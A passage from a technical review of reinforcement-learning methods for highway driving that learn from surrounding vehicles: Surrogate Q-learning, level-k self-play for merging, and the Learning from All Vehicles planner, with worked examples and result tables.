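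Judging from the design, the drawback of the single summary is that it makes other vehicles' actions harder to score, because positions in the scene are relative to the ego vehicle. DeepSet-Q makes decisions only for the ego vehicle, so a truck 20 metres ahead appears in its input at 20 metres. In the worked example, the Q-module has to work out that the truck is 20 metres ahead of the car from the car's own position of 25 metres and a summary of a scene in which the truck is at 45. Centring the scene on each vehicle would make this easier, but each vehicle would then need its own summary, and much of the saving would be lost.

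### Scene-centric experience replay

For each update, the system samples 64 scenes uniformly from the replay buffer and uses every vehicle in them, which gives 768 actions at twelve vehicles per scene. A scene with three vehicles around the ego vehicle adds four terms to the loss, and one with fourteen adds fifteen. Because the loss is divided by the number of scenes rather than the number of vehicles, the larger scene has nearly four times the influence.

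Huegle and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because driving among many close vehicles can be much harder than driving on an empty road. They called the technique scene-centric experience replay in 2020, and the 2022 conference version uses it without the name. An older method, prioritised replay, ranks stored steps by the size of their errors and draws those with the largest errors more often. Scene-centric replay doesn't need this ranking, because the number of vehicles is a rough measure of difficulty.

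To test the sampling, the researchers gave DeepSet-Q a correspondingly enlarged replay buffer and drew from it uniformly. They tried batches of 60 and 768, with 100,000 stored steps and 1.25 million updates. Surrogate-Q outperformed DeepSet-Q with both the small batch (p < 0.05) and the large one (p < 0.001). The large batch matches the number of actions that Surrogate-Q processes per update, yet it made DeepSet-Q significantly worse. That result comes from five training runs instead of the usual ten because each took so long.

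Both sampling methods favour crowded scenes equally, so the extra weight on those scenes probably does not explain the difference. Suppose a buffer holds two scenes, one with four vehicles and the other with thirteen. If the system draws scenes with equal probability and uses every vehicle in them, the crowded scene supplies 13/17 of the training terms in the long run. If it instead draws uniformly from a pool of all seventeen vehicles, the share is the same.

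With scene-centric replay, all the vehicles from one scene enter the same update. Huegle and colleagues suggest that this makes the direction of the updates more consistent. But the two networks also differ in their layers and inputs, so sampling may not account for the whole gain.

DeepSet-Q with the large batch took six days on a Titan Black graphics card, while Surrogate-Q completed the same number of updates in 12 hours. This twelvefold speedup is about what one would expect from summarising each scene once instead of once per vehicle.

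### Learning from 28 hours of driving

The main experiments used the ring road and the 260 test scenarios from the DeepSet-Q study. Huegle and colleagues compared Surrogate-Q with DeepSet-Q and LC2013, the rule-based lane-change model in SUMO.

In the first comparison, Surrogate-Q and DeepSet-Q both learned from 500,000 steps by a driver who changed lanes in 5 per cent of them. At two seconds per step, this is about 280 hours of driving, with some 25,000 lane changes by the test car. Surrogate-Q collected more reward (p < 0.001). The researchers then cut the data to 50,000 steps, or 28 hours, with about 2,500 lane changes by the test car. DeepSet-Q's performance fell sharply, and Surrogate-Q was again significantly better (p < 0.001). After training on those 28 hours, Surrogate-Q also beat the rule-based model in traffic of up to 60 vehicles (p < 0.01). In denser traffic the agents' results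 were closer, as in the earlier study.

The 28 hours are the test car's time on the road. With an average of thirteen vehicles per scene, the data contain roughly 360 vehicle-hours, more than DeepSet-Q had in the larger dataset. Fewer hours of test driving save money for a company that pays test drivers, but they don't show that the algorithm needs less experience.

In one experiment, the ego vehicle never changed lanes in the training data. DeepSet-Q learned to stay in its lane, because its data contained no other action. Surrogate-Q performed about as well as before, although other vehicles made every lane change in its data. The network must have applied what it learned from those vehicles' positions to the ego vehicle's, because it had no lane-change examples from which to learn a separate rule for that position.

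A test car is then no longer necessary for collecting data. Huegle and colleagues propose filming traffic from a bridge or a drone.

As in the DeepSet-Q study, the reward has no collision term and a safety module blocked unsafe lane changes, so the scores are weak evidence of how the agents judge risk.

### Lane changes by German drivers

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier drone recordings of this kind, covering 110,000 vehicles at six places on motorways around Cologne. The drone hovered beside the road and filmed about 420 metres of it. From above, no vehicle hides another, and drivers are unlikely to notice the filming. On average, the software located the midpoint of a vehicle to within 3 centimetres in each direction.

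Lane changes are rare in these recordings. Krajewski and colleagues count 0.10 per vehicle, and a typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds. That works out at about one lane change for every 68 two-second steps of an individual vehicle. Huegle and colleagues therefore kept only the five seconds before and after each lane change on three-lane roads. This left about 18,000 stored steps with 4,000 lane changes, or one for every four or five steps. (They give the size of the full dataset as 61 recordings and 147 driving hours, whereas Krajewski and colleagues report 60 recordings, 16.5 hours of film and 447 hours of driving by all vehicles together.)

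The agent trained on this data performed about as well as one trained on 50,000 simulated steps. Both were tested in SUMO, so the result shows that an agent can learn from human lane changes to drive among rule-based cars, but leaves open how well it would drive among humans.

The film's limited coverage may also have affected the data. Vehicles within 80 metres (the sensor range) of either end of the 420-metre section can have neighbours outside the picture. These two stretches make up 160 metres of the section.

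### What the method assumes about other drivers

Huegle and colleagues state that the other drivers must have the same actions as the ego vehicle, or actions that can be translated into them, and that the system must be able to detect those actions. The problems below are inferences from the design, and the published experiments do not measure how serious they are.

The first condition roughly holds for steering, since any vehicle on a motorway can stay in its lane or leave it. But "keep lane" also includes any change in speed while the vehicle stays in its lane. The ego vehicle's controller adjusts acceleration to reach the desired speed, whereas a human driver may keep the lane while slowing down to look for an exit. In the data, keeping the lane would then appear to reduce speed.

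Lane changes are easy to detect in the simulator, where each takes two seconds, exactly one step. On a real road, the lane number changes when the car crosses the marking, perhaps a few seconds after the driver decided to move. The system may record the start of the manoeuvre as "keep lane", and it misses attempts that the driver abandons. These errors should be larger with a moving car's sensors, which other vehicles can block, than with a drone.

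Differences between vehicles are harder to handle because the reward cannot correct for them. Using the ego vehicle's reward replaces the driver's own preferences, but the result of an action still depends on the driver's vehicle. A loaded truck that moves into a free lane picks up speed slowly, if at all. In SUMO, every vehicle was 4.5 metres long and had the same acceleration and braking, so the simulated experiments do not test this. About a fifth of the vehicles in highD are trucks.

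Top speeds varied in the simulator, from 7 to 29 metres per second across the driver types that Huegle and colleagues list. Suppose two cars are driving at 18 metres per second behind a slow truck, one with a top speed of 18 and the other with a top speed of 24. If both move into an empty lane, the first keeps receiving a reward of 0.75 per step, for a discounted sum of 7.5, while the second soon receives 1 per step, for a sum of 10. The network has no input for top speed, so its inputs for the two cars are the same at the moment of the lane change. If it averages the two outcomes, the target for moving left is 0.74 + 0.9 × 8.75, or about 8.62. For an ego vehicle that can do 24, the correct figure is close to 9.74.

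The error may be smaller in practice, because drivers who have nothing to gain from overtaking seldom do it. But sensible drivers also provide few examples of pointless or badly timed lane changes, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot explore for itself, as *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

Finally, the scene contains only what the ego vehicle's sensors can detect. Suppose a car 70 metres ahead moves left because it is catching up with a truck at 85 metres. The truck is out of range, so in the data the car appears to leave an open lane. If the car stays behind the truck instead, it slows down for no visible reason. Cars at the edge of the scene will often supply misleading examples like these, but the method gives them the same weight as cars nearby.

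In the simulator, the extra experience evidently outweighed such errors. The balance could be different in traffic with more kinds of vehicle.

### Why the highest score is not a forecast

The network gives three values for every vehicle, but the highest does not always predict what that vehicle will do. An example with a truck shows why.

The truck is following another truck at 18 metres per second, and the lane to the left is free. Its driver is happy at 18. The ego vehicle wants to do 24, and for simplicity assume that a vehicle moving left reaches its desired speed by the next step. By the ego vehicle's reward, moving left is worth

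0.74 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.74,

and staying for one more step before moving left is worth

0.75 + 0.9 × 9.74 = 9.52.

Moving left scores highest. With the truck driver's desired speed of 18, the same formula gives staying in the lane a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Moving left gains no speed and incurs a penalty of 0.01, for a total of 9.99, so the truck driver stays in the lane.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the value of the manoeuvre to the ego vehicle if it were in the truck's place, and the second gives its value to the truck driver. Only the second is relevant to predicting what the truck will do, and the driver might still overlook or misjudge a gap. To forecast the truck's action, the system would need to infer the driver's preferences from behaviour or use a model trained directly on what drivers do next.

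The scores are also poor measures of driving skill, because the same driving scores differently depending on the ego vehicle's desired speed. On the motorways in highD, Krajewski and colleagues found typical speeds of 80 kilometres per hour for trucks and 120 for cars. If the ego vehicle's desired speed is 120, the truck scores 0.67 and the car 1. If it is 24 metres per second, or about 86 kilometres per hour, the truck scores 0.93 and the car only 0.61, because the formula penalises driving above the desired speed as much as driving below it.

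The values for other vehicles don't directly affect the ego vehicle's decisions on the road, because it simply picks the action with the highest of its own three values. A wrong value for a truck can do harm only during training, through the weights that all vehicles share. The ego vehicle also doesn't use the truck's values to anticipate that the truck is about to pull out. Any anticipation has to come from the ego vehicle's own Q-values, which reflect how similar situations turned out in the data.

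### Other ways to use observed drivers

Later projects also learn from surrounding vehicles, but most do not score their behaviour with the ego vehicle's reward. *Learning by Watching* (Zhang and Ohn-Bar, 2021) converts the ego vehicle's observations to another car's viewpoint, infers that car's actions and trains a policy to imitate them. This deals with the viewpoint problem, at least for objects the ego vehicle can detect. However, imitation treats the other driver as an expert, whereas surrogate Q-learning can learn to avoid a bad lane change if the reward reflects its consequences. *Learning from All Vehicles* (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022) also trains on every vehicle it observes, and uses the trained model to predict what the other vehicles will do.

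On-policy methods can also learn from shared experience, with a correction. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent learns from the others' actions, weighting each action by the learner's probability of taking it divided by the other agent's probability of taking it. If the learner would move left with probability 0.3 and the other agent did so with probability 0.1, the example gets a weight of 3. These probabilities are available for simulated agents but not for human drivers. Q-learning doesn't need this ratio, so it suits recordings of real traffic better.

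*CtRL-Sim* (2024) applies offline reinforcement learning to recorded traffic to produce simulated drivers. Its reward has separate parts for reaching a goal position, colliding with other vehicles and hitting the edge of the road. A vehicle loses 10 points for a collision and earns up to 1 point per step for its distance from the nearest other vehicle, with the full point given at 15 metres or more. Because the goal is part of the reward, the same action can be good for one driver and bad for another. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), the simulated drivers differ even more because each receives its own reward weights as an input.

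*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) also uses the highD recordings. It places a deep Q-learning agent on a simulated highway, where models of human behaviour based on the recordings control the surrounding traffic. The human data shape how the other cars respond to the agent, whereas in Surrogate Q-learning the data supply examples of the agent's own task.

Some recent work still learns from one driver per scene. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses 744,832 recorded steps from nuPlan. The action in each step is the path the ego vehicle took over the next 3.2 seconds, and the paths of up to 48 surrounding vehicles serve as context. Scoring all of these paths with the ego vehicle's reward would be harder in a city than on a motorway. An observer can calculate the reward on a motorway from a vehicle's speed and lane, but the value of a left turn at a junction depends on where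 the driver is going.

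## Merging policies trained against earlier versions of themselves

A recording of traffic shows what other drivers did, but not how they would have responded if the ego vehicle had acted differently. Whether a merge succeeds often depends on that response. In 2020, several researchers therefore used trained policies to control the other cars in a simulator, usually policies from earlier rounds of the same training. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that nobody has to design harder scenarios for this kind of training, called self-play, because the traffic improves along with the policy.

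Using earlier policies also makes learning more stable than having every other car run the newest copy, as the later Gigaflow system does. A frozen copy's behavior doesn't change, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP for as long as that copy is in use. For this reason, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which trains agents to play games against themselves, draws a saved opponent at the start of each episode.

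### Tang's zipper merge

Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, studied a zipper merge, where drivers joining a road cross paths with drivers leaving it. Within a short distance, most cars in the right lane need to move left and some in the left lane need to move right. Tang traced the lanes from a satellite image of a real road. Each car starts on one of three lane segments and has to reach a destination picked at random from three options. Up to ten other cars are present. The policy sets the ego vehicle's steering, acceleration and turn signal ten times a second.

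The policy takes as input a top-down image and a list of 76 numbers. The image is 128 by 128 pixels, centred on the ego vehicle, and shows the lanes, the route and all the vehicles. The list includes the position, velocity, acceleration, orientation and turn signal of the eight nearest vehicles. A convolutional network processes the image, a few ordinary layers process the list, and a final layer combines the results. The image can show any number of vehicles but is too coarse for exact distances, which the list provides only for the nearest eight.

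Under the rewards Tang chose by hand, a car earns 100 points for reaching its destination, and loses 500 for a collision and 250 for leaving the road. Smaller terms reward speed and penalise jerky steering, drifting off-centre and needless signalling. If we count only the points for success and collision, an attempt is worth making when its chance of a crash is below one in six.

Training used PPO and had three stages. In stage 1, all the other cars were rule-based: they followed the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes when they found a large enough gap. In stage 2, rule-based cars made up 30 per cent of the traffic, the finished stage-1 policy drove another 30 per cent, and the policy in training drove the remaining 40 per cent. In stage 3, 10 per cent of the cars were rule-based, 20 per cent were driven by the stage-1 policy, 30 per cent by the stage-2 policy and 40 per cent by copies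 of the current policy. The three stages took about 278 hours of simulated driving in total.

Tang tested the policies in 250 random trials for each kind of traffic. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination and, in brackets, the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Driver | All rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half stage-1 | Stage-2 mix | Stage-3 mix |
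|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 (0.8) | – | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 94.8 (4.0) | 77.2 (12.4) | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 96.0 (3.6) | 91.2 (4.4) | 95.2 (3.2) | – |
| After stage 3 | 93.2 (6.0) | 94.8 (4.8) | 95.2 (4.4) | 98.2 (1.4) |

Tang summarises the result as a rise in successful merges from 63 to over 98 per cent. However, the 63 per cent is for a rule-based car among other rule-based cars, and the 98 per cent is for the final policy in traffic where 40 per cent of the cars are copies of it. In purely rule-based traffic, most of the gain came from stage 1, before any self-play. Self-play brought no clear further improvement there, and the final policy crashed in 6 per cent of trials.

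The stage-1 policy did well among rule-based cars, but when copies of itself drove half the traffic, its success rate fell to 77.2 per cent (second column) and it crashed three times as often. Tang attributes this to overfitting to the predictable behaviour of the rule-based cars. Two further training stages, which used self-play, raised the success rate in this traffic to 94.8 per cent.

The remaining collisions most often happened because the car in front stopped suddenly. The ego vehicle tried to brake but sometimes couldn't stop in time. In one case it did stop, and the car behind ran into it. In another emergency, the policy turned the wheels to the right while braking, without leaving its lane. Tang also describes more ordinary driving skills, such as signalling and waiting for a neighbouring car to pull ahead, or accelerating past a car to reach a gap.

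### Level-k reasoning

Tang chose the mix of drivers by hand. Level-k reasoning, an idea from behavioural game theory, offers a more systematic way to build a pool. It describes people who think only a few steps ahead about each other. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule and doesn't consider what others will do. A level-1 driver makes the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on:

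π_k = the policy with the highest expected return when all other drivers follow π_(k−1).

To train such drivers, a researcher writes the level-0 rule, fills a simulator with cars that follow it, and trains one car among them by reinforcement learning. This produces the level-1 policy. The researcher then freezes that policy, installs it in all the other cars and trains a new driver, which becomes level 2.

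Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* that the policies may never converge as more levels are trained, but if they do, the result is a Nash equilibrium. They add that two or three levels describe human behaviour better than an equilibrium does, so there is little reason to train many more.

### A two-car merge, level by level

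Suppose a merging car and a car on the main road are about to reach the same spot at the same time. Each driver can go or yield. The table gives invented rewards for one of the drivers:

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −100 | 10 |
| Yield | 6 | 4 |

In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) have level-0 drivers plan as if all other cars were standing still, so a level-0 driver goes. A level-1 driver expects the other car to go and yields, because yielding is worth 6 and going is worth −100. A level-2 driver expects the other car to yield and goes, because going is worth 10 and yielding is worth 4. A level-3 driver would yield, like the level-1 driver.

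If the level-0 rule is instead to brake for every merging or approaching car, a level-1 driver can safely go, and a level-2 driver, expecting this, yields. The rewards are the same as before, but the cautious and pushy drivers have swapped levels, so a driver's style can come entirely from the level-0 rule.

In both versions, drivers one level apart interact well, but two cautious drivers may wait for each other indefinitely, and two pushy ones may crash. Tian and colleagues found both problems at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Three cautious level-1 cars blocked each other at a T-junction, and groups of three pushy level-2 cars collided at all three types of junction tested. These outcomes depended on the cars' starting positions and did not occur every time.

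### One level below, or all of them

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, trained each level of driver only against the level directly below it. They used a 600-metre, five-lane ring road with up to 125 other cars. The level-0 driver brakes or accelerates depending on the car ahead and never changes lanes. A learning driver observes up to nine neighbours: the car ahead in its own lane, and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the two lanes on either side. Levels 1 to 3 each took about 20 hours to train.

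A driver trained this way has no experience with drivers at other levels. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) measured the consequences in *Act to Reason*, using a simulated motorway merge with 1,050 runs per test. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Driver | Traffic one level below | Traffic of its own level | Mix of levels 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
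| Level 2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Level 3 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Every level was safest in the traffic it had trained in. Level 1 was by far the most fragile, and about 90 per cent of its collisions in mixed traffic were with the car in front. Köprülü and Yıldız also trained a driver that chooses every half-second which of the three learned policies to follow. It collided in only 1.5 per cent of runs in mixed traffic, but it had also trained in that kind of traffic.

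Bouton and colleagues mixed the levels from the start, training level k against drivers drawn evenly from levels 0 to k − 1. In the two-car example with a pushy level 0, a level-2 driver would meet drivers who go and drivers who yield equally often. Going without looking earns 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45 on average, and always yielding earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. A driver who watches the other car and goes only if it slows down earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. If every other driver yielded, watching would earn no more than going without looking, so training would not favor it.

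Bouton and colleagues tested their drivers in a traffic jam with gaps of 1 to 6 metres and a stopped car blocking one lane. Drivers at odd levels learned to merge out of the blocked lane, and those at even levels learned to stay in the open one. The level-3 driver, for instance, trained with level-0 and level-2 cars in the open lane and level-0 and level-1 cars in its own. The network took the eight nearest cars within 30 metres as input and processed each with the same weights. Twice a second it chose a desired speed of 0, 3 or 5 metres per second and whether to change lanes. The Intelligent Driver Model handled the braking, but no rule checked the gap before a lane change, since few gaps would have passed.

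In tests with 50 cars and 500 runs per condition, the level 1, 3 and 5 policies merged successfully more than 90 per cent of the time at every level of traffic. Levels 3 and 5 handled higher-level drivers better than level 1 did, including some that level 3 had not encountered in training. Level 5 was hardly better than level 3.

All the learned policies collided in more than 2 per cent of runs, though they were safer than the hand-written level-0 driver. The reward may partly explain the collisions. A collision subtracted 1 point and passing the stopped car added 1, so the penalty for a crash was much smaller relative to the reward for success than in Tang's formula. Bouton and colleagues suggest improving the reward and adding an emergency braking system.

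### Do real drivers resemble the pool?

A pool provides varied traffic that reacts to the learner, and training one can take little compute. Each level in the traffic jam took an hour to train on a single processor. But the experience is useful on a real road only if human drivers behave like some of the drivers in the pool.

Albaba and Yildiz checked this against recordings of 2,168 drivers on the US-101 motorway and 1,835 on Interstate 80. For each situation that a driver had been in at least three times, they tested whether the driver's choices could plausibly have come from the level-k model. On average, the model passed in 76.7 per cent of situations on US-101 and 71.5 per cent on Interstate 80. A model that picks actions at random passed in about 34 and 15 per cent, respectively.

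Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, and with three observations it can detect only a large one. With a minimum of five observations, the level-k model's pass rates fell to 72.7 and 64.5 per cent, but the random model's fell further, to about 21 and 6 per cent, so the level-k model does capture some of how these drivers behave. Much of its success depended on precise inputs. When the network received distances and speeds only in rough categories such as "close" and "far", the pass rates with three observations were 40 and 46 per cent.

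A pool can also contain the right drivers in the wrong proportions. Rahmani and colleagues list this among the limits of level-k models, because the mix of levels varies with the traffic situation. In the two-car example, going without looking is the better choice if fewer than about 5 per cent of other drivers go. A policy trained against a pool with 3 per cent pushy drivers could learn to go without looking, and would then crash often on a road where 20 per cent of drivers are pushy. *CHARMS* (2025) models the proportions explicitly by giving each driver beliefs about how common the other levels are.

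Another approach is to estimate the other driver's level during the drive. Tian and colleagues' controller starts with a probability for each level. Every quarter of a second, it checks which level best predicts the other car's latest action and raises that level's probability. With their settings, a level that starts at 50 per cent rises to about 62 per cent after one matching action. The controller resolved several conflicts that fixed levels could not, although in one case the ego vehicle and a cautious car spent too long yielding to each other at a roundabout. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar method that infers the level from how the other car accelerates. Both methods have to choose among the levels even if a driver fits none of them.

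More variety in the pool should make such drivers rarer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fictitious self-play as drawing opponents evenly from all past versions of a policy. This helps keep the policy from forgetting how to handle old opponents and from cycling through strategies that each beat the one before, two weaknesses of simple self-play that *AgilePE* (2026) lists.

But past versions of one policy tend to drive alike. They have usually learned from the same reward, and may share a convention about who goes first that humans don't follow. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore takes only 75 per cent of opponents from the learner's own history. The rest come from a fixed group of 20 outside policies, including four that were trained only for fast laps and take high risks. *ReWAM* (2026) keeps the levels but learns the drivers'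 responses to each other from expert demonstrations, which bases them more closely on real driving.

### Levels within a single update

Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea on a much smaller scale. When several agents learn together, they normally all update at once, each in response to the others' old policies. The new policies may then fit together badly. Reddi and colleagues treat this ordinary update as a trial. They return to the old weights and calculate every agent's update again, this time in response to the others' trial policies. Repeating this gives higher levels:

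θ_i^(k) = θ_i + η ∇J_i(θ_i, θ_others^(k−1)).

θ_i is agent i's old weights, J_i is its expected return, ∇J_i is the direction of change in its own weights that raises that return fastest, and η is the step size. Ordinary training is the case k = 1. In an example with two points trained to meet, the ordinary update moves each point toward where the other was heading before the update. With more levels, both directions get closer to the straight line between the points.

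In the driving experiments of 2020, a level-2 driver came from a full training run and could be added to a pool of drivers. In this method, level 2 is an intermediate calculation repeated at every update. The method helps agents coordinate when they learn together, but it doesn't produce a range of cautious and pushy drivers. It also needs the other agents' updated policies during training, which a simulator can provide for simulated drivers but not for humans.

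Reddi and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. On nine of 11 maps based on the battle game StarCraft II, a version of PPO with k = 2 matched or beat every other method. Higher levels added little in most tests, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to k. The experiments covered only cooperative tasks, in StarCraft and with simulated robots whose joints were divided among several agents. Merging is partly competitive because each driver would prefer to go first, but Reddi and colleagues leave competitive settings to future work.

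## Learning from All Vehicles: predicting other cars with the car's own planner

A researcher using a simulator knows the policy that drives each car and the car's destination, but on a real road, the ego vehicle can observe how another car moves without knowing where its driver is going. It can forecast the other car's next few seconds by running its own planner from that car's position. Learning from All Vehicles (LAV), which Chen and Krähenbühl built for the CARLA simulator in 2022, does this for every car it detects.

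LAV's planner learns by imitation, without rewards, to reproduce paths that cars actually took. This report includes LAV among the reinforcement-learning systems because it uses one model for both planning and prediction. Surrogate Q-learning also applies one network to every vehicle, but it scores the vehicles' actions instead of predicting their paths.

### One planner for every car

LAV has no access to other cars' sensors, so it infers their surroundings from the ego vehicle's cameras and laser scanner. A perception network turns these readings into a map seen from above, with a list of learned features for each small patch of ground. To plan for a car, LAV cuts out the part of the map around it and rotates that part to match the car's heading.

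The planner can only transfer from one car to another if the features around them are similar. Chen and Krähenbühl therefore trained the perception network to mark the road and lane lines and to detect vehicles and pedestrians, because these tasks are the same from any viewpoint. The network also has to detect the ego vehicle itself, which helps make the features at its position more like those of other cars.

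The ego vehicle also can't observe other cars' steering and pedal movements, so the planner produces waypoints instead. These are a series of ten future positions, which the simulator logs for every car. A conventional controller then turns the ego vehicle's waypoints into steering and acceleration.

The planner also needs to know roughly where the driver is heading. CARLA gives the ego vehicle a high-level command for this, such as "turn left" or "follow the lane". The training loss for the ego vehicle is

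L_ego = ‖y − M(f, c)‖₁,

where y is the recorded path, f is the cut-out piece of the map, c is the command and M is the planner. The bars mean that the absolute errors in all coordinates are added up. For other drivers the command is unknown, and Chen and Krähenbühl expected that any hand-written rule for guessing it from the path would make too many mistakes. They had the planner draw a path for every command and counted only the error of the closest one:

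L_other = min_c ‖y − M(f, c)‖₁.

### A driver with two possible commands

Suppose an oncoming car reaches a junction and turns left. The table shows invented paths with three waypoints instead of ten. Each pair of numbers gives a waypoint's distance in metres to the left of the car's starting point and ahead of it.

| Path | First waypoint | Second waypoint | Third waypoint | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
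| Recorded | (0, 5) | (1, 9) | (5, 12) | – |
| Planner, "follow the lane" | (0, 5) | (0, 10) | (0, 15) | 10 |
| Planner, "turn left" | (0, 5) | (2, 9) | (6, 11) | 3 |

The loss is 3, the smaller of the two totals. Training moves the left-turn path closer to the recording and leaves the other path unchanged. When the next car drives straight, the same rule corrects the "follow the lane" path. A planner without commands would have to fit one path to both cars, and that path could end up anywhere between turning left and going straight.

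Early in training, all the paths are poor, and one command's path may happen to fit most cars best. That command would then receive most of the corrections, fit even better, and could end up covering every manoeuvre. To avoid this, Chen and Krähenbühl gave the other cars little weight at first, so the planner learned mainly from the ego vehicle, whose commands are known. The other cars' weight after i updates is 1 − 0.8^(i/4000), or 0.2 after 4,000 updates and 0.67 after 20,000.

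Commands distinguish turning left from going straight, but not going from waiting. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) give the example of a cyclist who may either cut in or yield. They trained TransFuser, another imitation system that outputs waypoints, on an expert that drove at 0, 7, 18 or 29 kilometres per hour, but TransFuser drove at every speed in between. This can help the ego vehicle, because it slows down when the situation is unclear. But if another car will either stop or keep going, a forecast of an intermediate speed is wrong in both cases. Chen and Krähenbühl acknowledge that LAV represents no alternatives beyond the commands.

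### From perfect labels to raw sensors

The planner first trains on the simulator's exact record of roads and vehicles. A second planner, which receives only the map built from sensor readings, then learns to reproduce the first planner's paths, a process called distillation. This provides more training data than the recordings do, because the first planner produces a path for every command. If a car went straight, the second planner also learns the left turn that the car could have made. At this stage, LAV also trains a classifier to estimate how likely each command is for each of the other cars.

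Training on perfect information can produce behaviour that makes no sense with imperfect sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed a rule-based CARLA expert so that it ignored road users outside the learner's camera view and braked more cautiously. On routes of about two kilometres, a learner trained on the changed expert had a driving score of 34.05, compared with 22.51 for one trained on the original, although the expert drove no better than before. This problem is probably worse for a planner that learns from other cars. Another driver may brake for a pedestrian hidden from the ego vehicle by a parked van, which gives the sensor-based planner an example of braking for no visible reason.

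A refinement network then corrects the ego vehicle's path five times, using the satellite-navigation position of the next target point on the route. LAV has no target points for other cars, so it forecasts their movements with the planner without this refinement.

### Stopping for a path that another car might take

While driving, LAV runs the planner on each detected vehicle, once per command. It discards the paths whose commands are unlikely and compares the rest with the ego vehicle's plan. If any of them leads to a collision, the ego vehicle makes an emergency stop. (A separate network, trained on the ego vehicle's recorded braking, handles traffic lights and other hazards.)

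In the example of the oncoming car, suppose the ego vehicle plans to drive straight across the junction. The classifier gives "follow the lane" a probability of 0.7 and "turn left" 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, LAV checks both paths, finds that the left turn crosses the ego vehicle's path, and stops. With a threshold of 0.4, it checks only the straight path and drives on. A low threshold protects against surprising turns but causes more stops for turns that never happen.

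LAV's forecasts don't depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do, so it can't represent an oncoming driver who would wait if the ego vehicle went first, and it can only respond to a conflict by stopping. *CoSel* (2026) describes a more flexible check. For each of many candidate plans, it tests both the plan and the option of braking to a standstill against the predicted movement of every road user, including those outside the ego vehicle's view that roadside sensors or other connected vehicles report.

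### What the driving tests measured

The public CARLA leaderboard ranks systems by driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic offence. In early 2022, LAV ranked first with 61.85, 25 points ahead of the next entry, and completed 94.46 per cent of its routes. It was trained on 400,000 frames, while two earlier systems near the top had needed 1 million and 40 million. By 2023, according to Jaeger and colleagues, the best scores had passed 70. Nguyen and colleagues reached 95 in 2025 on Bench2Drive, a different CARLA benchmark with routes of only about 150 metres.

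LAV led mostly because it completed more of its routes. It hit other vehicles 0.70 times per kilometre, the same rate as the third-placed entry, which completed only 69.84 per cent of its routes.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and Krähenbühl trained slightly older versions of it in four simulated towns and tested them on four routes in two other towns, in four kinds of weather. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

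| Version | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LAV | 45.20 ± 6.35 | 91.55 ± 5.61 | 0.92 ± 0.42 | 0.33 ± 0.50 |
| Trained on ego vehicle only | 38.56 ± 1.86 | 84.76 ± 5.12 | 1.17 ± 0.50 | 1.82 ± 0.06 |
| No distillation | 28.23 ± 2.27 | 81.05 ± 6.04 | 2.08 ± 0.34 | 7.87 ± 0.15 |
| No refinement | 12.69 ± 2.86 | 35.85 ± 2.91 | 9.15 ± 3.88 | 9.50 ± 2.02 |

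Training on all vehicles added less than 7 points to the driving score, about as much as the spread between runs of the full system. The clearest gain was in collisions with fixed objects, which suggests the extra paths mainly taught the planner to stay on the road. The difference in collisions with vehicles was well within the spread between runs. Chen and Krähenbühl had expected a bigger effect, and think the perception training already helped the ego-only planner handle unfamiliar situations.

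Other vehicles were also useful only at short range. Including those within 5 or 15 metres gave nearly the same driving score, but extending the range to 25 metres lowered it to 37.42. At that distance, the laser scanner returns at most a few dozen points per car. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) also trains an imitation planner on surrounding vehicles and discards those with interrupted tracks or physically implausible movements.

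Chen and Krähenbühl report no test with the collision check switched off, so it is unclear how many crashes the forecasts prevented. The planner's driving performance may also be a poor measure of its forecasts. The unrefined planner forecasts the other cars, and the last row of the table shows that the car completed barely a third of its routes without refinement. The unrefined planner may still forecast well over a few seconds, because small errors have less time to build up than on a whole route, but the driving score doesn't measure that.

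Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the large effect of refinement comes mainly from the target points, which lie in the middle of the lane and so give the car somewhere to steer after an error. When they forced LAV's car out of its lane, its planned path led toward the nearest target point. TransFuser completed 84 per cent of its routes when they trained it with target points, but only 56 per cent when they trained it with commands alone. If they are right, much of LAV's success depended on target points, which are never available for other drivers.

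### PsiPhi-Learning: separating a driver's wishes from the road

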